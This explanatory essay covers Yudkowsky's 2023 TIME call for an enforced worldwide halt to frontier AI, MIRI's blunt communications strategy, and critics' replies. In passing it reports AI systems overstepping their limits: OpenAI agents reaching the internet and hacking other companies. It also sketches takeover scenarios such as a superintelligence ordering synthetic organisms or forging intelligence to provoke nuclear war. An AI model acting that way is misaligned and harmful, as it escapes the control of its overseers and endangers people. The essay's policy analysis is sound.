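# Asking for a full AI shutdown: Yudkowsky's 2023 Time op-ed, MIRI's communications strategy and their critics

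## What did Yudkowsky ask for in Time, and why did he include the use of force?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. According to TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and many people regard him as a founder of that field. On 29 March 2023 he published an op-ed in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which called for an indefinite, worldwide and enforced halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at the time and the large training runs that produce them. People worried about AI have argued ever since about this "full demand",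 the halt stated openly as the goal.

Much of their argument concerns the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics takes seriously. In early 2023 a worldwide halt lay well outside it. Someone who fears AI can ask only for measures already inside the window, or can ask for everything that seems necessary and hope the window moves. Yudkowsky took the second approach, and in 2024 MIRI made speaking just as plainly its official communications strategy.

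Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and thousands of others asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including that of Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, but Yudkowsky did not sign.

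### Why six months could not be enough

The op-ed warns about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds it under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody can interpret the vast arrays of numbers that make up modern AI systems, and nobody knows how to make these systems care about human beings, though he allowed that it is possible in principle. A superintelligence that didn't care about people would have other uses for the atoms they are made of, and they would lose any contest with it as surely as a ten-year-old loses to a chess engine. Keeping the system on computers would not help. Laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers send by email, so a clever enough system could use such orders to create artificial organisms.

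Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it wouldn't kill everyone, could take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it, and that a lab might cross the critical threshold without noticing. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he considered cause for panic, and he thought DeepMind had no plan at all. He said that researchers who privately feared catastrophe kept working because they expected others to go on without them. He concluded that the rest of humanity had to solve this collective action problem for the industry.

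Six months is plainly too short compared with thirty years. Yudkowsky still said the pause would be better than no moratorium and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he complained that they understated the danger and asked for too little.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are open to dispute. Yudkowsky guessed the thirty years by analogy with the history of AI, without estimating what alignment research still has to solve. The larger dispute is whether extinction is likely or merely possible. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at book length in 2025, and a reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, judged the central thesis still unproven.

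### The demands

Yudkowsky asked governments to do the following:

- Impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.
- Shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and all large training runs.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the coming years.
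- Make immediate multinational agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving elsewhere.
- Track all GPUs sold.
- If intelligence finds a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

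Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on computing power for training to fall over time because training algorithms improve. With a fixed ceiling, developers could build a more capable system every year on the same hardware. He refused an exception for militaries because, he wrote, if the United States moved first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and he would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters.

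The open letter's signatories also wanted oversight of large pools of computing power, but they expected training to resume under better rules. Yudkowsky set no date for resuming it. He included force because, on his premises, an AI trained in a single datacenter outside the ban could kill everyone, including people in countries that had joined. A moratorium that any country could decline would therefore protect nobody, and the willingness to strike was meant to extend it to countries that refused.

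### Why he said it in public

Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the AI industry first heard about extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such an AI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He argued that people who respond so sensibly deserve to hear how bad the situation is and what it would take to get out of it, and that nobody should tell them a six-month moratorium will fix it.

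Yudkowsky also had a political reason. He thought policymakers would agree to so large a demand only if they realised that business as usual would kill their own children. A minister who had heard about a milder danger would have no reason to accept sacrifices on this scale. Yudkowsky offered no evidence in the op-ed for this empirical claim about persuasion.

In an addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected no government to adopt the proposal, and that he expected everyone to die. He was describing what a coalition of nuclear powers could do if enough people one day decided they wanted to live. This makes it hard to read the op-ed as an opening bid from someone who would settle for less.

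### Violence, treaties and nuclear weapons

Some readers immediately accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered on 30 March that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he wrote, and an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He took from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein the rule that a political writer should state such consequences without euphemism. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks restrictive housing rules are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them, and he said a gunman who called the councillor violent would be misusing the word. He added that lawful force is not always good and unlawful force is not always bad.

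This refutes the charge that he was inciting individuals, but it is a weaker defence of the airstrike. A city councillor enforces rules on residents who live under a common government, whereas a country that never joined the agreement has not accepted the rule that the airstrike would enforce. Critics pointed out that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories. Yudkowsky did not dispute this. On 31 March he conceded that an alliance which declared its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", and he cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Without that strike, he suggested, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

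At Osirak, a state did destroy a facility abroad because it feared what the facility would produce. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and historians still dispute how the raid affected its weapons programme. More recently, in October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three datacenters belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, as Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. So an attacker can reach datacenters even inside a nuclear power. But Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own datacenters in a war already under way, so the episode is weak evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would respond to a coalition's ultimatum.

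On 31 March, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, which was the most damaging reading of the op-ed. He wrote that the allies should destroy the datacenter even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. The risk of nuclear exchange was that the other side would retaliate, and he still supported the taboo against first use. He wanted the allies to announce all this well in advance, because he thought both world wars started from a lack of clarity about what would trigger military force.

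The op-ed supports his correction, since it mentions an airstrike and a risk of nuclear exchange but never a nuclear first strike. Even so, governments following his policy would knowingly accept some chance of nuclear war, and his better-informed critics objected to that.

### The case against nuclear brinkmanship

Some of the sharpest of these critics belonged to the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction risk is common. They imagined the roles reversed, with Xi Jinping deciding that AI was an imminent threat and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before China bombed the datacenters of Silicon Valley. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and know that giving in would invite more ultimatums from China or anyone else who had seen the tactic work. At the deadline China would either back down, with nothing gained,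 or strike and perhaps begin a nuclear war. In the meantime the Americans would probably have hidden their datacenters and sped up their AI research for defence, at the expense of safety. The threat would have raised the risk of nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI. Having many treaty signatories make the threat together does not help, because a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty has the same reasons to refuse.

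The critics also argued that governments afraid enough of AI to risk nuclear war could instead cut a holdout country off from chips, trade and the internet, and spend trillions on alignment research. Extinction would then be less likely than it is today, which would weaken the case for risking nuclear war. Enforcement depends on intelligence about hidden clusters. Such intelligence can be wrong, and governments have gone to war over weapons that did not exist, as in Iraq in 2003. A hostile AI could also start a nuclear war by forging intelligence reports.

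All of this leaves a great deal hanging on how likely one thinks extinction is. Write *p* for the extinction risk if nobody threatens strikes, *d* for the amount by which the threat lowers it, *q* for the probability of nuclear war that the threat adds, and *h* for the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The threat is worth making only if

*d* > *q* × *h*.

Since *d* cannot be larger than *p*, a low estimate of extinction risk limits what the policy can achieve. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. At that figure, if a nuclear war is half as bad as extinction, a threat that removed the whole danger would be worth making only if it added less than ten percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Yudkowsky puts *p* close to 100%, so by his estimate there is little left to lose.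 A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* argued that at a risk of about 1% nearly everyone would agree that the proposals are "deranged", while at 50% or more everyone would join the crusade against the machines.

A high *p* is necessary to justify the policy but not sufficient. If the critics are right that nuclear powers do not yield to ultimatums, *d* is zero whatever *p* is.

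Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in his addendum. He imagined a coalition of Britain, the United States and China, all convinced that a large GPU cluster might annihilate them and saying so beforehand. Such a coalition would rather strike the cluster than tolerate it, so its threat would be more credible than a lone country's ultimatum that looks like a bluff. Defenders of the op-ed added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first and that smaller countries would probably comply. That seems right for small countries, but it is much less convincing for Russia, Yudkowsky's own example, and it doesn't address what happens if the United States or China stays out.

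### First reception

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the op-ed at the White House press briefing on 30 March, within a day of its publication. In the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), he quotes the line about everyone on Earth dying and asks Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that it "does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed, and Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that there was a comprehensive process, referred to the administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights from the previous October, and thanked him for the drama. The next questioner, who wanted to ask about an American reporter in Russian custody, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic". *White House responds to concerns about AI development* (Fox News) adds that the National Security Council had not sent a comment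 more than 24 hours after being asked for one.

Laughter is an unsurprising response to a policy so far outside the Overton window. But the more modest six-month letter got no more from the administration that afternoon. Jean-Pierre had answered a question about it moments earlier by citing the same blueprint and the same comprehensive process. Others took Yudkowsky seriously. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) set out his argument in April without mockery and noted how much further it went than the letter.

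### The restatement of 2026

The question of violence returned early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that police say they found on him a document about "our impending extinction" that also threatened Altman. The Future of Life Institute's president condemned the violence. The campaign group PauseAI said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. Gunfire followed at the same house within three days, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

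Yudkowsky's archive on the forum LessWrong dates his response, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, to 13 April 2026. In it he kept the distinction he had drawn in 2023 and argued for it more fully. In a working state, he wrote, lawful force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can predict and avoid it. For example, a person who pays taxes does not get shot. He wanted a ban on superintelligence to work this way for everyone, including Altman.

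Most of the essay argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, even setting morality aside. A ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too. Executives and researchers are replaceable, and if one company fails, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. Attacks would also lose the movement the public sympathy that a treaty depends on.

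Yudkowsky's policy has shifted a little. In 2023 he wanted all large GPU clusters shut down. The draft treaty he describes in 2026 would gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of datacenters, allow their use only under international supervision, and halt any further rise in general capabilities. Force remains the last resort, but his example is now North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he thinks the great powers should warn it that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons, and should do so if diplomacy failed, even though North Korea has roughly fifty nuclear bombs. He doubts that it would retaliate, and he finds a small, isolated holdout an easier case than Russia was.

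He also complained that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. TIME had given him one day to write the piece, but he thought he had phrased that passage carefully. The paraphrase has some basis, since an airstrike on a datacenter is a bombing in ordinary speech. But it leaves out the states, the treaty and the failed diplomacy, so a reader could think he was encouraging individuals to attack datacenters with truck bombs.

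One reader who commented on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states reliably provide it. The reader argued that governments also use force capriciously, and that when Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to legitimacy rested on norms the Crown had broken, not on being part of the state. The same doubt applies to a coalition that bombs a country outside its treaty. Yudkowsky has a good answer about predictability, since the country would be warned in advance. But he doesn't settle who has the authority to make law for a country that refused to sign, and whether the strike would be lawful depends on that.

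## How does MIRI's communications strategy work, and what has MIRI done with it?

Yudkowsky wrote the op-ed under his own name. In January 2024 MIRI itself announced that it would pursue much the same goal, and in May it published a plan for persuading other people to share that goal.

### Why MIRI turned from research to persuasion

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. He came to think this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, recounted this history in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* to explain another change in strategy. Soares had already written in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and by 2023 MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that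 anyone would solve alignment in time.

Meanwhile, the public had taken extinction risk more seriously than MIRI expected. The op-ed was TIME's most visited page for a week. Months after the laughter in the White House briefing room, Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, while senators took notes. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

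Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's advantage beyond the short term. Government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the labs still needed technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, and she thought MIRI was better suited to supplying these than philosophical arguments for the public. She also doubted that regulation would get far within one to three years.

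A reader who commented on the update worried instead that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being hard, and the field then seemed to make progress, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That rule is fair when the progress is real, but it helps less in the case that also troubled the first reader, where the progress is illusory but most people can't tell.

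### The argument for bluntness

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, set out the reasoning in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, posted on 29 May 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a worldwide halt to frontier AI development will prevent misaligned, smarter-than-human systems from destroying humanity.
2. Politicians work by compromise, so the usual process will grind most bills meant to keep humanity alive down into something ineffective.
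3. Policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws if, and only if, they understand that such systems would kill everyone, including their own children.
4. Nothing but the full, undiluted message will bring them to that point.

If all four are true, incremental framing cannot produce a halt, even if it wins many votes. Incremental framing means asking for limited measures that could pass now, in terms politicians already accept. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

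Half of the third premise looks doubtful. It is plausible that no government would accept such sacrifices without understanding the danger, but much less clear that understanding would be enough. Soares reported in 2025 that members of Congress praised his book in private but would not endorse it in public. He also quoted J.D. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about runaway AI. When an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. These politicians had grasped at least part of the danger, and something else held them back. MIRI could answer that they had not fully understood it, but then it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the premise.

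People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and preserve her credibility by not sounding strange. She rejected this advice for three reasons. First, hardly anyone was speaking candidly, because many organisations were already building coalitions and trading concessions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Second, audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, and probably most important in her view, MIRI was asking for something enormous, and watered-down speech would not move anyone to do it.

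MIRI's strategy is to say publicly what it believes about the danger of AI and the remedy, even when that sounds extreme. Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but she expected its candor to preserve its reputation for straight talk. She also thought it very likely that MIRI was making some mistakes.

Duleba's reasons leave it unclear what the other organisations should do. If MIRI is filling a gap, they can carry on as they are, and the movement benefits from having both kinds of speaker. But if softened messages cannot bring about a halt, much of their work is wasted. Duleba did not press that point, but Soares did a year later.

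### Audiences, channels and work left to others

MIRI wanted above all to reach policymakers and their staff. Many of them cannot check technical claims, so it also wanted to reach the people they turn to for advice, particularly those with a background in national security who are used to thinking about risk. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It addressed the general public because elected politicians want to please voters. Technical readers still mattered because Duleba wanted MIRI to put itself "on trial" before people who could find the flaws in its arguments.

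Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a website or a book, stays useful for years. Wave content, such as an interview or a social media post, responds to the news and soon disappears. Someone might first hear of MIRI on a talk show, look it up, read the book, and then follow it online for regular reminders. She decided to start with rock content because an interview achieves little if a curious listener finds nothing good to read afterwards. Her planned projects included a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for complications the book would leave out.

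MIRI left protests and grassroots campaigning to other groups, though some of its staff took part as individuals. It also left other groups to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Duleba thought nobody could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late. She also didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time and energy were already a bottleneck, and she hoped to find another spokesperson.

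### The off-switch

While openly making the case for a halt, MIRI also asked governments and labs for an "off-switch," which Duleba described as a "less dramatic request" for them to act on in the meantime.

MIRI uses "off-switch" to mean an ability that governments would have, rather than a button that stops a misbehaving machine. In the mission update, Bourgon defined it as the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project, or to impose an indefinite moratorium on the whole field, if policymakers later decide that this is necessary. Duleba's definition adds that the controls on computing power must be international and sufficient to halt any dangerous AI development, and that labs and governments need streamlined procedures for using them. A country does not have an off-switch in this sense if it can only fine developers after the fact, or if it can close its own datacenters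 but has no agreement with other countries.

An off-switch doesn't require anyone to stop, so a legislator who thinks extinction is unlikely can still support it as insurance. But it is still a large request, because governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. MIRI's researchers have written at length about how to verify both. A bill for an off-switch would also have to go through the same legislative process that Duleba expected to ruin other bills, and she did not explain why it would fare better.

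MIRI wanted the off-switch as well as the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, compares four possible futures. In one, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In another, countries slow one another's AI projects through sabotage and deterrence. The paper concludes that only the future it calls "Off Switch and Halt" avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

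In June 2026, Anthropic made a partial concession, writing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. This is close in spirit to the off-switch. MIRI shared the statement in its newsletter that month and said it was an excellent time for supporters to contact their political representatives, but it told them to ask for support for an international halt.

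### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (mid-2025), Soares extended the case for bluntness to everyone who works on AI policy. He wanted them to say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often". He judged cowardice by what someone says rather than their tone, so a person can be courageous in his sense and still be perfectly polite. He acknowledged that a speaker who comes across as arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash.

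He contrasts two people who voice the same fear. The first is plainly embarrassed by it, so listeners treat it as embarrassing. The second presents it as an obvious and serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs have also spoken about, and listeners are more likely to take it seriously.

He also described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He said that AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity, and that this might begin in as little as three years.

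His other example was SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of large AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares asked why anyone who believed that everybody was going to die would propose annual reports. He thought the mismatch between the fear and the request looked "fishy", and that people often notice it and look for a hidden motive, such as a wish to protect large companies from competition.

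The dinner shows that advocates can be more timid than their audience, but not that plain speech changes minds, since the official held his view before anyone at the table had voiced it. People had also suggested to Soares that politicians just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and he could not share everything he had heard in private to prove otherwise. The point about fishiness is stronger, but it applies only to people who present a lesser worry in place of their real one. Someone who is honestly worried about both nuclear proliferation and extinction can mention both.

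### A slow first year

MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. They hired three more by the end of April, and Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year. Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, described the year frankly in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*.

The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a global halt, but they disagreed about how other people think. By spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Senior staff had spent years watching clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments in many different ways. The new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences, who might struggle to follow any technical argument. Each camp often doubted that the other's approach would work. A staff retreat in August settled some of the differences, and the team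 turned to experiments for others. One writer tried out services for rapid message testing, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

The strategy depends on a claim about what makes people understand, but MIRI had committed to the undiluted message before its own staff agreed on how an audience would receive it. Howe wrote that they still had much more testing to do.

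The team also missed its 2024 launch dates for the new website, after trouble with web developers, changes of plan and many false starts on the text. Howe said some staff were disappointed by how little they had published, and that in 2025 they intended to err toward publishing before they were fully satisfied.

*The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, appeared in February 2025 as the new site's main explainer. It introduces newcomers to the argument that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would therefore be lethally dangerous. It concludes that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can still avert catastrophe.

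### The book and the treaty

The short book on Duleba's list became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, published on 16 September 2025. Soares had noticed in private meetings with officials in Washington that the message was getting through, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right. In its July 2025 newsletter, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI".

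MIRI ran the book's launch as a campaign. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares explained to supporters that preorders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the bestseller lists, and that early preorders affect how many copies shops stock and promote. The publishers had told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of becoming a bestseller. MIRI offered online events to people who ordered early, and later published discussion questions and offered support for reading groups.

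The book reached seventh on the New York Times bestseller list. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing, and the next month he cited it when announcing a bill on keeping AI controllable. MIRI (2026) called his bill a positive sign but repeated that the problem needed international coordination. By then its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

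Officials need to know what a government would sign, which is more detail than a bestseller has to give. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a sample international treaty in late 2025 to demonstrate that countries could enact a global halt. Its companion work on verification covers how to track the location of AI chips, make sure that nobody uses them for large-scale training, and evaluate what AI models can do. MIRI has also compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures, in a memo it updated in October 2026, to show that China is willing to discuss global rules. This work makes the demand more concrete than it was in TIME and answers the objection that nobody knows what a halt would look like, but not the objection that the great powers won't agree to one. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public forum on the danger in April 2026, he said there had been no serious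 discussion of it in the Senate.

### What changed in 2026

The central claim has hardly changed. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares repeated the op-ed's prediction of extinction almost word for word. He added that a weaker claim, that extinction is at least 10% likely if companies rush ahead, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers.

MIRI's way of making the case has changed more. In 2024 Duleba did not expect anyone to be able to demonstrate the most worrying abilities in time. By the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien could point to real incidents. Their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies that summer. Such incidents show that developers can lose control of today's systems. They support the claim about superintelligence only to the extent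 that one expects the failures to persist as systems become more capable.

MIRI now also talks about more than extinction. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would become more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. It openly states both its main worry and its reason for covering the other subjects, which distinguishes its approach from the tactic Soares had criticised, in which people hide their main worry behind a smaller one.

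MIRI has also softened its position on protests. In March 2026 it gave its readers the time and place of a San Francisco march organised by another group, Stop the AI Race, at which Soares planned to speak. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major lab did the same, which is far less than an enforced worldwide halt.

In November 2026 MIRI launched *Do not accept*, an advertising campaign made with the creative agency Don't Panic. Its website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. According to the site, visitors have accepted that AI systems are already escaping control, that their makers don't understand how they work, that companies keep breaking their safety promises, and that "this will very likely kill everyone". The last term is that the companies can't stop because someone else might build it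 first, and it appears with a film about a possible treaty. Visitors can then add their names to a message telling AI companies that they do not accept these terms.

This is as blunt as anything Duleba had in mind, but the request is much smaller than the full demand. It is also addressed to companies, whereas the 2024 strategy focused on governments. The evidence is uneven too. The first item listed under the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone is a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI labs, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 5% could sign it.

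Within days, rcc, a LessWrong user who shares MIRI's concern, complained in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that neither the campaign's video nor its website defines superintelligence, and that viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The video says that superintelligence threatens everything people love and asks viewers to oppose it, but gives no reason to believe in the threat. It makes them feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already knew. Viewers have to visit the website for the argument, and rcc doubted that they would bother.

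Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* how machines might turn on their makers. He thought many people respond better to an emotional appeal if the arguments come afterwards. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because if a cause never advertises, it looks as if few people care about it.

The replies treat the video as what Duleba calls wave content, which is meant to send people to something more durable. That is a reasonable defence of a short advertisement. But the 2024 strategy depends on people understanding why superintelligence would kill them, and a viewer who remembers only that MIRI is alarmed does not yet understand this.

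## Why do critics prefer smaller demands, and how do MIRI's defenders answer?

Many of MIRI's critics agree that AI could kill everyone but disagree with MIRI about how likely that is, what governments would pass, and how advocates should talk in public. A critic can side with MIRI on one of these questions and against it on the others. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation start-up Mechanize, thinks the risk is too small to justify a halt. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes the danger seriously but thinks tougher bills are more likely to fail. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, objects mainly to loud public campaigning. The blogger Scott Alexander would like a global pause but doubts that one will happen, and he thinks some of the people calling for a stop are damaging the fallback plans.

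### The incremental case

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *GPT2, Five Years On* (2024) that in policy "a little goes a long way". He would rather push a couple of ideas that are good in any future than rely entirely on one confident theory of the danger. He most favours having governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. People disagree about AI policy largely because they make different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, so better measurement helps whoever turns out to be right.

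Clark had come to oppose a worldwide shutdown, along with licences for developers and new bureaucracies. He argued that governments seldom give power back, so any power they gain now is the least they will hold later. He also thought that people who expect extinction tend to overlook how unpopular their proposals are, and therefore how much opposition they create. In trying to raise an army to save the future, they end up equipping "an army from the present that seeks to fight for its rights". Clark has an interest in the matter, since a halt would stop his company's main work.

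A year later Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagined how the warning sounds to a senior official. Her day starts with a war in Europe, possible inflation and a classified briefing on planned attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless she acts now. Clark wrote that people who bring this message often don't recognise "how completely crazy they sound". The experts she consults contradict one another, and everything she might do has drawbacks. Export controls would anger a large industry, a new institute would take staff from other work, and passing a law would use up political favours across a coalition. Even if she succeeded, most people would never have heard of the disaster she averted.

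This doesn't clearly favour small requests. If even voluntary commitments demand so much of an official, she may be able to make the effort only once, and MIRI would want her to make it for something that could work. Clark conceded that most policy moves will seem "wildly unsatisfying relative to the scale of the problem".

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued that a popular movement would waste AI safety's existing credibility. Leicht's reasoning was that nobody yet knows which policies will work, so advocates have to change their demands as the technology changes. A small group of specialists can do that, but members of a mass movement judge the movement by its specific demands and can take a change of goal as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would have been stuck with an unworkable demand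 by 2025. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk.

Leicht also thought the movement would hurt people outside it. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators had voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, a result he credited to public opposition that politicians believed was genuine. He thought they would discount such opposition if they could trace it to AI safety donors. He also worried about the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. He accepted that moderates can benefit, but only when people can tell them apart from the radicals, which is difficult when the same donors may be funding both. He preferred narrow organisations such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation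 against child sexual abuse material.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to MIRI, which mostly leaves grassroots campaigning to other groups. The demand for a worldwide halt also goes out of date more slowly than a threshold tied to one generation of models. Leicht's own example of a successful movement is the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united people with different grievances behind a single policy. He wrote that AI safety has no goal of that size, but a worldwide halt is one. His narrow organisations could also run into the trouble he wants to avoid. If donors who fear extinction pay for a campaign about copyright, an opponent can expose the connection, and the campaign will look "fishy", as Soares says such things do.

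A coalition broad enough to win might also want something different from what MIRI wants. The 2026 exchange *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* includes the argument that people with everyday complaints about AI would be satisfied with a pause in their own country. These allies do not need international verification, which is hard to arrange and takes a long time. MIRI could therefore help build a majority for stopping AI and get only a national ban, which on MIRI's own premises would not prevent extinction.

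Other critics would change only the order in which advocates raise their concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to worry about extinction risk. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view and appeals instead to the democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. An advocate could follow this advice and still ask for a worldwide halt. MIRI's news service now covers jobs and privacy for much the same reason.

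### SB 1047

The case both sides know best is California's SB 1047, which Soares described as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. That understates the bill, because the final version would also have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. But he was right that its authors didn't present it as a defence against extinction.

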